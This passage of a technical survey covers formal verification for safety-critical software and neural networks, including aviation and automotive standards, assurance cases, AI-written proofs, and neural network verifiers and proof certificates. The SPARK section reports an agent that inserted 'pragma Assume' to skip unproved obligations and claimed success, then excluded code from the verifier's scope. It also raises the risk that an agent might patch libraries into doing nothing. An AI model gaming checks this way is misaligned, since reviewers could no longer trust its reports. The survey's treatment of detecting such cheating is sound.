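Standards bodies are trying to fill this gap, but most of their documents are unfinished. In aviation, EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aircraft equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August and September 2025 on a draft of the committee's main document, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It called the document a "process standard", so most of the clauses are probably process requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from that August, gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft and now gives December 31, 2026, with use cases and other supporting material to follow in June 2027.

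Until then EASA relies on its own guidance, which includes an objective calling for "quantifiable generalization bounds", or limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data it learned from. Statisticians can prove such limits, usually by assuming that the new data come from the same source as the old. The proof can't establish whether next winter's weather over the Alps will meet that assumption. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was still exploring formal methods for networks as an acceptable means of compliance, and would at first refuse trained components at the two highest assurance levels. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains.

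The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace asked it to consider a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the two agreed on a means of compliance. Collins's evidence included descriptions of the training data and test results. This network is unusual because it replaces a slow conventional algorithm, which could serve as a formal specification: for every permitted input, the network's suggestion must be within a set number of feet of the algorithm's answer. A network that recognises runways in camera images has no such algorithm to be checked against.

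For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a maker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which summarizes the draft, also mentions data quality, verification techniques and the evidence that such an argument needs. ISO already plans to revise the document. *ISO/AWI 8800-1* and *ISO/AWI 8800-2*, entries from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), list a vocabulary and a set of general requirements as newly registered projects.

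ISO/IEC TS 22440 will apply across industries, alongside existing safety standards such as IEC 61508. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists three situations:

- AI performs a safety function.
- A safety function without AI guards a system that uses AI.
- AI helps to design, develop or verify a safety function.

The pump's limiter is a guard without AI, and an AI system that wrote the limiter's proof would fall under development and verification. BSI adds that the series will discuss in general terms how security threats affect safety. The series is still a draft, and comments on its volume of examples closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. For now, engineers have a technical report, listed in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), that covers the same three situations but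 offers guidance instead of requirements.

Article 15 of the AI Act places duties on makers of high-risk AI systems, though these do not yet apply. Some are fairly specific, such as the duty to address attempts to corrupt the training data, but the article sets no threshold and does not mention proof. A joint committee of the European standards bodies, JTC 21, is supposed to supply the detail. In December 2025 it was working to a new timetable with strict limits on the time for resolving comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

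### Joining proofs to other evidence

Because no standard consists only of provable clauses, a proof has to sit next to test results, records and expert opinion. The usual way to arrange them is an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its requirements in its intended use. For the pump, part of one might look like this:

```
Claim: the pump does not overdose patients on this ward

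  A  50 ml/h is safe for these patients          clinical studies
  B  The limiter never outputs more than 50      machine-checked proof
  C  The pump runs the code that B is about      build records
  D  The motor delivers the rate it receives     bench tests, servicing
  E  Nurses load the right drug and strength     training, ward audits
```

The proof establishes B but does not reduce the doubt about the other lines. If one motor in a thousand runs fast, better proofs about the limiter will not help. The step from the five lines to the top claim is also a judgement. A reviewer might notice that two pumps connected to the same patient could deliver 100 millilitres an hour even when all five lines are true.

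Every assumption of the proof has to appear in the case as a claim with its own evidence. For the array routine, the condition that callers pass the true length would become a new claim, supported by a proof about the caller or, failing that, by a code review. Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate boxes for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

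An expert usually has to connect a tool's output to the safety case by hand. Dantas and colleagues, who include ESBMC's lead developer, identify several gaps between what ESBMC produces and what an auditor needs. ESBMC searches for violations by following a program's execution up to a chosen depth and passing the resulting formula to an SMT solver, which determines automatically whether any values satisfy it. It can also prove some properties for runs of any length. When ESBMC finds no violation, it can write a file called a correctness witness, but the file doesn't link the result to a numbered requirement. Dantas and colleagues want an agreed mapping from proofs, traces and coverage reports to the categories of evidence in each standard. They also want ESBMC to write its results in a form that existing tools could place directly in a GSN diagram, and they consider this feasible.

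Two of the gaps concern what ESBMC can analyse. Software in cars and aircraft calls standard libraries whose source code the analyst often lacks, so ESBMC needs a model of each library. Checking that a model matches the real library is a separate verification problem, and the library may change with every release. ESBMC also cannot yet read the main languages for designing chips. Aviation authorities cover chips under a separate standard, DO-254.

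Dantas and colleagues consider tool qualification the most significant gap. Under the aviation standard DO-330, developers who rely on a tool's results without checking them independently must show that the tool is trustworthy. They need a document stating what the tool should do, a plan for verifying that it does so, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that everyone uses the qualified version. A research tool changes constantly, and each change may require a new qualification. The makers of the analyser Astrée and the compiler GNAT Pro deal with this by qualifying a frozen version while they continue developing another. Proof certificates could reduce this work. If a large tool produced proofs that a small checker could verify, developers might need to qualify only the checker, which would rarely change.

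### Judging a specification without reading all of it

A buyer who accepts the checker still has to judge the specification, which may be long. Even the specification of the memory-safety policy for Appel's Sparc checker was long. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, proposes attaching short restatements in simpler vocabulary, each with a machine-checked proof that the full specification implies it, so a restatement can be weaker than what the supplier proved but not stronger.

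For the pump, the full specification might be:

```
S:  for every r, if r > 50 then out = 50, and if r ≤ 50 then out = r
```

Two restatements are "the output is never above 50" and "a request for 60 gives 50". Both follow from S, and a nurse can understand them. The second is a test case turned into a theorem, which Hickey describes as the most familiar form of restatement. Concrete cases like this also guard against empty theorems, because if the supplier had proved S only under a condition that no real pump satisfies, the unconditional statement about 60 would not follow.

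A supplier who chooses all the restatements can pick ones that make the specification look good, so the reader should ask about others. Someone who asks whether "the output is never negative" follows from S will learn that it does not, since a request of −5 gives −5. The method would also separate the two readings of Article 12. Without knowing what "for every `u`" means, a hospital could ask whether "a record made on the first day is still in the log on the hundredth" follows. It follows from Reading 2 if the pump is in use that long, but not from Reading 1.

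Hickey stresses that no checker can establish whether a specification matches what people want. He therefore has people write the requirements in prose before any code exists. AI agents check the draft for inconsistencies and omissions, the writer's answers to interview questions are recorded, and the revised text sets the criteria for success in advance. Afterwards, no agent may weaken a statement to make its proof succeed. A standards committee could use a similar procedure, though its members may not agree on the answers.

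The evidence so far comes from one project. Over five weeks, Hickey directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a chip design. The project has about 1,900 lines of restatements and roughly 20,000 lines of Lean for the rest of the system. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods who reviewed the statements himself, and he does not claim that the method would work as well for others. A fair test would give auditors without his training a specification containing a planted error and compare how many found it with and without the restatements.

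## Producing proofs for ordinary code, and what they cost

Once people have agreed on a specification, somebody has to prove that the code meets it. For ordinary code, the two main ways to do this are to annotate the code and leave the logic to an SMT solver, or to build the proof step by step in a proof assistant.

### Annotating code for a solver

Dafny, Verus and SPARK are solver-based verifiers. Dafny is its own language, Verus verifies Rust programs, and SPARK is a subset of Ada. In each, the programmer writes loop invariants and gives every routine a contract that states what the routine requires of its caller and what it guarantees in return. The verifier computes verification conditions from the annotated code, much as Necula and Lee's generator did, and passes them to the solver.

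Necula and Lee's method showed only that the array routine reads permitted memory. In Dafny, a programmer can also prove that the sum is correct:

```
function Sum(a: seq<int>, k: nat): int
  requires k <= |a|
{ if k == 0 then 0 else Sum(a, k-1) + a[k-1] }

method Total(a: seq<int>) returns (s: int)
  ensures s == Sum(a, |a|)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant s == Sum(a, i)
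  {
    s := s + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The function at the top defines the sum of the first `k` numbers, and the `ensures` line requires the method to return that sum for the whole array, whose length is `|a|`. The second invariant states that after `i` passes, `s` holds the sum of the first `i` numbers. To confirm that one more pass preserves it, Dafny has to establish this condition:

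```
if 0 ≤ i < |a| and s = Sum(a, i), then s + a[i] = Sum(a, i + 1)
```

Dafny uses the solver to search for values that make the condition false. If the solver proves that none exist, the condition holds for every array. If it finds some, the programmer gets a counterexample, which may reveal a bug or just a missing annotation. The solver can also run out of time without an answer.

Without the second invariant, the program is still correct, but Dafny rejects it because the first invariant does not mention `s`. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write such annotations.

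### Building the proof in a proof assistant

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user states a theorem and enters commands that break it into smaller goals. To prove that the loop above computes the sum, the user might choose induction on the number of passes. The assistant then generates two goals: to prove that the invariant holds before the first pass, and to prove that if it holds after `i` passes, it also holds after `i + 1`. The user continues until no goals remain, and a small kernel checks every inference.

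This is slower, but it works for theorems that no solver can prove. It also keeps large, complicated solvers out of the trusted base.

### The cost before AI

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers used Isabelle to prove that the C code does what its specification says. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and roughly two verified lines of C per person per working day. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that writing the kernel took only about two person-years.

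CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

Few suppliers could justify such costs for software that changes every month, since a change to the code can break the proof. seL4 and CompCert were unusual in that each was a small piece of code that many other programs could rely on.

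### AI learns to write proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. As Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, a model that hallucinates nonsense has to try again.

Early agents needed expert help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager". In July 2025, a team working on a blockchain spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction its network accepts can pay its fees. About a year later, category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimated that agents could do more than 95% of that proof and cut the time to under a week, but nobody repeated the work to test the estimate.

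In benchmarks, AI models were much better at writing code than at proving things about it. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* tried successive OpenAI and Anthropic models, up to April 2026, on 20 tasks from the Verina benchmark. The models wrote code that passed the tests 75 to 95 percentage points more often than they proved that a reference solution met its specification, so at most a quarter of the proofs succeeded. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and a fixed prompt may understate what an agent can do when it can run the checker hundreds of times and read the errors.

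Results were much better when agents worked inside a system built for the purpose. *lf-lean* describes how the formal-methods company Theorem had AI translate all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean. A program used each original statement to generate a theorem that any faithful translation must satisfy, so nobody had to write specifications by hand. The AI produced translations with valid proofs for 97% of the statements.

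### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Theorem and Anthropic then applied the same idea to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a program on enormous numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests for many open-source projects. Each project's developers supply a fuzz harness, a short routine that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. A fuzzer tries as many strings as time allows, whereas Anthropic and Theorem wanted a proof that no string under 64 megabytes makes the harness fail.

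Lim and colleagues describe the procedure, which its makers named OSS-Verify:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one self-contained program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that force a crash whenever the program misuses memory or does something the language leaves undefined.
2. A generator combines the program with formal descriptions of RISC-V instructions and Linux processes, and outputs the theorem to be proved.
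3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the generator produces a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The added checks let one requirement, "never crashes", cover a whole class of security flaws. Without them, a program could read the wrong memory and keep running. The theorem also requires the program to finish normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. The proof then establishes that the output always matches the original for inputs within the limit.

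An agent could prove that a library never crashes by patching it until it does nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. They also logged and audited every patch.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, totalling 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4 needed 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer relative to the code. They also establish less, since most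 show only that a test program doesn't fail, whereas seL4's proof shows that the kernel does its job. The length matters less than it would have in 2009, because only a machine has to read the proofs, but somebody still has to pay to generate and check them. Lim and colleagues write that the token cost (the bill for the text the model processes and writes) must fall before such proofs can become routine. They also list as an obstacle the inability to reuse a proof when several programs share a component.

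The work also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Users benefit from the fixes even if they never check a proof.

In a few cases, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published description of the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard interpreter. CPython has no official formal rules, so the researchers also compared the two interpreters on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases.

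The theorem's formal models cover only programs that run on a single thread and contain all their libraries in one file, and they do not account for faulty hardware. The 64-megabyte limit is easier to change because the generator can produce a theorem with a higher limit, though Claude must then redo the proof.

### One harness, one way of using the library

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification for a library. Developers write harnesses to push random bytes through the code quickly, so a harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof covers only that order.

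They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness opens the stream, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. The read function contains a bug: it limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. On the first read the two lengths are equal, so OSS-Verify can prove that the harness never crashes. But if another program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, which runs 16 bytes past the end.

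Reading a stream in pieces is ordinary, so a buyer who saw this library labelled "verified" would be badly misled. If the infusion pump's maker used a library with such a proof, its engineers would have to compare the pump's calls to it with those in the harness.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with "verification harnesses". A verification harness treats its input bytes as a list of operations, such as open, read 40, read 40, close, and carries out every operation that the library's rules allow. It skips operations that misuse the library, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof that no input crashes this harness would show that no program can crash the library by using it properly. AI agents extract the rules from the code and documentation, and express the permitted order of calls in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events. The researchers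 have checked and published harnesses for 29 libraries.

These theorems are harder to prove because the proof must cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have published them as open challenges. The rules also become part of the specification, so if an agent mistook a legal call for misuse, the harness would skip that call and the proof would not cover it.

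### Verifying x86 programs and Python

Few servers use RISC-V chips; most use x86, an older and more complicated processor family that is harder to describe formally. On October 30 the security companies Zellic and V12 released a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) writes that he believes it is the first published proof to do so for a program of this kind. One demonstration gives little evidence yet about cost, but it suggests that Anthropic and Theorem chose RISC-V for convenience and that the method also works on other chips. Like them, Zellic works on the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the proof, and the method can handle code from many languages.

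Other researchers have agents rewrite the source code in a proof assistant and prove properties of the copy. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a function passed only after a second agent had reviewed it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The project had produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe how ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

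This is a productive way to find bugs, but it gives a weaker guarantee because the theorems are about the Lean copy, and only tests connect that copy to the C code people run. An Anthropic engineer had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus similarly say that the fixes were real, but that the exercise did not show that the rest of the code was correct.

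### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what agents can do with a solver-based verifier. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write security software in SPARK, first with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then with Claude Opus 4.8. The human supervisor chose between designs and reviewed specifications but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. After each attempt, the verifier, GNATprove, listed the proof obligations (its name for verification conditions) it could not prove, and the agent revised the code or its annotations.

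| Module | Lines of code | Obligations proved | Strongest property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in most of the rest |
| IKEv2 (private networks) | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix (secure messaging) | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correct parsing; no run-time errors elsewhere |
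| SSH (remote login) | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |

"No run-time errors" means no overflow, no reading outside an array and no use of a variable before it has a value. The total of 49,280 obligations somewhat overstates the agents' share because it includes the hash map, which a human wrote along with its contracts. Without the hash map, GNATprove proved 44,241 obligations for about 76,000 lines.

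The solvers could not prove a few obligations, including an identity about rearranging an 8-by-8 block of bits in the AES cipher. The agent switched to Isabelle for these and wrote the proofs step by step. It had already read a summary of how to use Isabelle, and it needed no human help with the proofs.

Philipp estimates that this approach cut the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, based on work on FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable program and proof. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 when time spent reviewing and writing instructions for the agent is included. FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees to the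 AI companies. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. An expert would have been faster than a junior developer, and both versions proved only the absence of run-time errors, so the factor should not be applied to proofs like seL4's.

The same FrodoKEM code contained a mistake that the proofs did not catch. It packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. GNATprove accepted the code because packing the wrong number of bits causes no run-time error, but the official test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In the SSH code, the agent combined two ingredients of a key in the wrong order. Every proof obligation passed, and the opening exchange with another computer succeeded, but OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, could not interpret the first encrypted message. In both cases, the specification did not include the property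 that failed.

The proofs also do not cover timing. A routine can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes, so Philipp used measuring tools to look for such leaks. Another limitation is that the proofs are about the Ada source code, and the compiler that turns it into the running program has no proof like CompCert's.

When the agent could not prove some obligations, it cheated by inserting `pragma Assume`, an instruction to take a statement as true without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the instruction. The agent then began to mark whole sections of code as outside the verifier's scope. Philipp could not ban this marking completely because code that communicates over the network legitimately needs it, so a person has to review each use. A customer who receives SPARK code with a clean report would be wise to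 search the code for both instructions before relying on the report.

### Which parts of an AI system this reaches

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents a report for public discussion on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. The projects above suggest that the answer depends on the layer of infrastructure.

The best candidates for proof are the libraries that read files, decompress data and encrypt connections. They are fairly small, they handle untrusted input, and agents have already produced proofs for many of them. It is also feasible to verify a small kernel that separates one customer's work from another's, as people verified seL4 before AI could help. Linux, which most AI servers run, is thousands of times larger than seL4, and a proof about its zlib code covers a tiny part of it.

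Software that spreads an AI model's calculations over many graphics processors looks harder to verify because it runs thousands of operations at once, and OSS-Verify's formal models cover only one thread at a time. The companies that run large AI models often change this software to make it faster. Cheap proofs would help them keep up with these changes, but only once someone has written a formal model of the graphics chips and how they share memory.

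## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Proving properties of a neural network's outputs requires a proof about the network itself, not just the server that runs it. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function such as relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Most networks that people verify have no loops, so the proofs don't need loop invariants. Verification is still difficult because a network may contain thousands or millions of relus, each of which can either pass on its input or output 0.

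A network verifier takes a network `f`, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It tries to settle whether this statement is true:

```
for every x in X, f(x) is in Y
```

The verifier either finds a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, or shows that none exists. Users most often describe X and Y with linear inequalities, such as a lower and an upper limit for each input (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

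For the infusion pump's network, X could contain all readings with a heart rate between 78 and 82 and a blood pressure of exactly 120 over 80. Y could contain all pump rates within 1 millilitre an hour of the rate recommended at a heart rate of 80. This is an example of robustness, which requires that small changes to an input `c` cause only small changes in the output:

```
for every x, if distance(x, c) ≤ ε, then distance(f(x), f(c)) ≤ δ
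```

Researchers began studying robustness after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify an image.

### Bounding and splitting

A network with two inputs and two relus is enough to show how verifiers work:

```
y = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2),   with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1
```

Suppose the supplier wants to prove that `y` is never below −0.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The sum `x1 + x2` lies between 0 and 2, and so does its relu. The difference `x1 − x2` lies between −1 and 1, so its relu lies between 0 and 1. So `y` is at least 0 − 1 = −1, which is true but too weak. The bound is loose because the method treats the two relus as independent. The first can't be 0 while the second is 1, because the first is 0 only when both inputs are 0 and the second is 1 only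 when `x1` is 1.

Linear relaxation preserves some of the connection between them. Let `f1` and `f2` be the outputs of the two relus. Since `x1 + x2` is never negative, `f1` equals `x1 + x2`. The graph of the second relu is a bent line, which lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. This gives `f2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2`, and therefore:

```
y = f1 − f2  ≥  (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
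             =  x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2
             ≥  −1/2
```

This bound is just enough to prove the claim. It could not prove that `y` is at least −0.4, although that is also true, because the straight line allows `f2` to be as high as 0.5 when both inputs are 0. The real value of `f2` there is 0.

Splitting removes this error. If `x1 ≥ x2`, then `f2 = x1 − x2` and `y = 2·x2`. If `x1 ≤ x2`, then `f2 = 0` and `y = x1 + x2`. In both cases `y` is at least 0, which is above the required −0.5. Verifiers split larger networks in the same way, using a procedure called branch and bound. They compute a bound, stop if it proves the property, and otherwise split on a relu that could be in either state and compute a new bound for each case.

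The two leading approaches differ mainly in how they compute bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes alpha-beta-CROWN, which pushes linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor and can handle many cases at once. The alphas in its name are adjustable numbers that set the slopes of the lines bounding each relu from below, and the program searches for the slopes that give the tightest result. The betas are adjustable numbers that bring the condition behind each split, such as `x1 ≥ x2`, into the calculation. Marabou instead passes the weights and limits to a linear-programming solver and ignores the relus at first. If the solver finds no solution, the case contains no counterexample. If it finds a solution that also satisfies the relus, that solution is a counterexample. If the solution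 doesn't satisfy them, Marabou splits on a relu and tries again.

Every split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided ReLUs could require up to 2^300 cases. In practice, good bounds settle most ReLUs without a split. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient on every network, though nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. A particular network may still be easy to verify.

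### The multipliers in a proof certificate

When a verifier closes a case, it can record how. Suppose that a counterexample to the claim about `y` exists, so that `y < −0.5`. The certificate gives a multiplier for each known fact. When the checker multiplies the facts by these numbers and adds them up, every variable cancels and an impossible statement remains:

| Fact | Multiplier if x1 ≥ x2 | Multiplier if x1 ≤ x2 |
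|---|---|---|
| f1 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f2 − x1 + x2 = 0 (first case only) | −1 | |
| f2 = 0 (second case only) | | −1 |
| y − f1 + f2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 − y > 0 (the supposed counterexample) | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **−0.5 > 0** | **−0.5 > 0** |

In the first case, for example, the three equations add up to `y − 2·x2 = 0`. Adding twice `x2` and `−0.5 − y` leaves −0.5, but the facts imply that this sum is greater than 0. Only equations may have negative multipliers, because a negative multiplier would reverse the direction of an inequality.

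Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a certificate needs at most one more multiplier than there are variables. The example has five variables (`x1`, `x2`, `f1`, `f2` and `y`), and the second case uses the maximum of six multipliers.

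The certificate also has to justify treating the first relu as `x1 + x2`. It does so with a lemma, a small proof that the rest of the certificate can use. Adding `x1 ≥ 0` and `x2 ≥ 0` gives `x1 + x2 ≥ 0`, so the relu leaves its input unchanged. Finally, the checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs. Without this check, a supplier could leave out a case in which the property fails.

Multipliers can certify a bound from linear relaxation too. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker then has three things to confirm: no multiplier is negative, the weighted constraints add up to the expression in question, and their weighted limits add up to no more than the claimed bound. For the straight-line proof above, the constraints are these:

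```
f2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1/2     multiplier 1
x1 + x2 − f1 ≤ 0           multiplier 1
−x1 ≤ 0                    multiplier 1/2
−x2 ≤ 0                    multiplier 3/2
```

They add up to `f2 − f1 ≤ 1/2`, which is the same as `y ≥ −1/2`. A checker needs only multiplication and addition to confirm this.

### From aircraft collision avoidance to VNN-COMP 2026

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote properties for it, including that a network must not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

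In 2017 the verifier Reluplex, a forerunner of Marabou, took between seconds and days on each of these ACAS Xu problems and did not finish all of them. At VNN-COMP 2026, the field's annual competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the networks don't always do what their designers wanted.

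The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, of which alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner, solved 3,164. A selection of its results shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
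| Predictors of aircraft-part life | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems, even though VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, and VGG-16 uses functions that are easy to bound. The competition's designers also tend to choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the success rates don't show how often a supplier could verify its own network.

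Ladner and colleagues also reported that eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, had the most of these failures, with 955. Its developer found a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and even alpha-beta-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Claude Code write it in two months.

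Further errors may have gone unnoticed, because when tools disagree, the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Buyers could avoid relying on the verifier if it produced a certificate. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues explain in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) that a mature verifier is too large and complicated to prove correct. Most verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and an attacker can exploit the rounding errors to obtain a false proof.

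A counterexample needs no certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. Proving that none exists can require a large file. A version of Marabou released in 2022 records its whole search as a tree. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each endpoint holds a list of multipliers like those in the table above. The tree may also contain lemmas. Some of these files may be unavoidably long. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that a method that always gave reasonably short proofs would settle whether the classes NP and coNP are equal, a major open question in mathematics.

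*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measures the files and presents ways to shrink them. Marabou saves every lemma in case it becomes useful, so the paper's program traces which lemmas each endpoint depends on and deletes the rest. It also removes lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. In the example, the final sum is −0.5, so the first case would still end in a contradiction if the checker knew only that `x2 ≥ −0.2`. If a lemma had raised that limit from −0.2 to 0, the program could delete it.

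The following averages cover problems that all their methods solved. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers:

| Networks | Proof size before and after | Seconds to verify before and after | Seconds to check before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| Digit classifier (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 15 → 15 | 6 → 1 |

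For the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer on average than the verification runs. (The verification times include problems with counterexamples, which need no proof.) Checking the shrunken proofs was considerably faster than verification on all three benchmarks.

Isac and colleagues gave Marabou one processor core, 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for each of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The original version ran out of memory on 57 of them. The best new version never ran out of memory and solved 151 within the time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN needed less than two minutes for each problem in the VNN-COMP competition, but it ran on a graphics processor and produced no certificates. Isac and colleagues tried every VNN-COMP benchmark that the proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle, and the largest network had seven layers of 250 neurons. For anything much bigger, a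 buyer currently has to trust the verifier or run it again.

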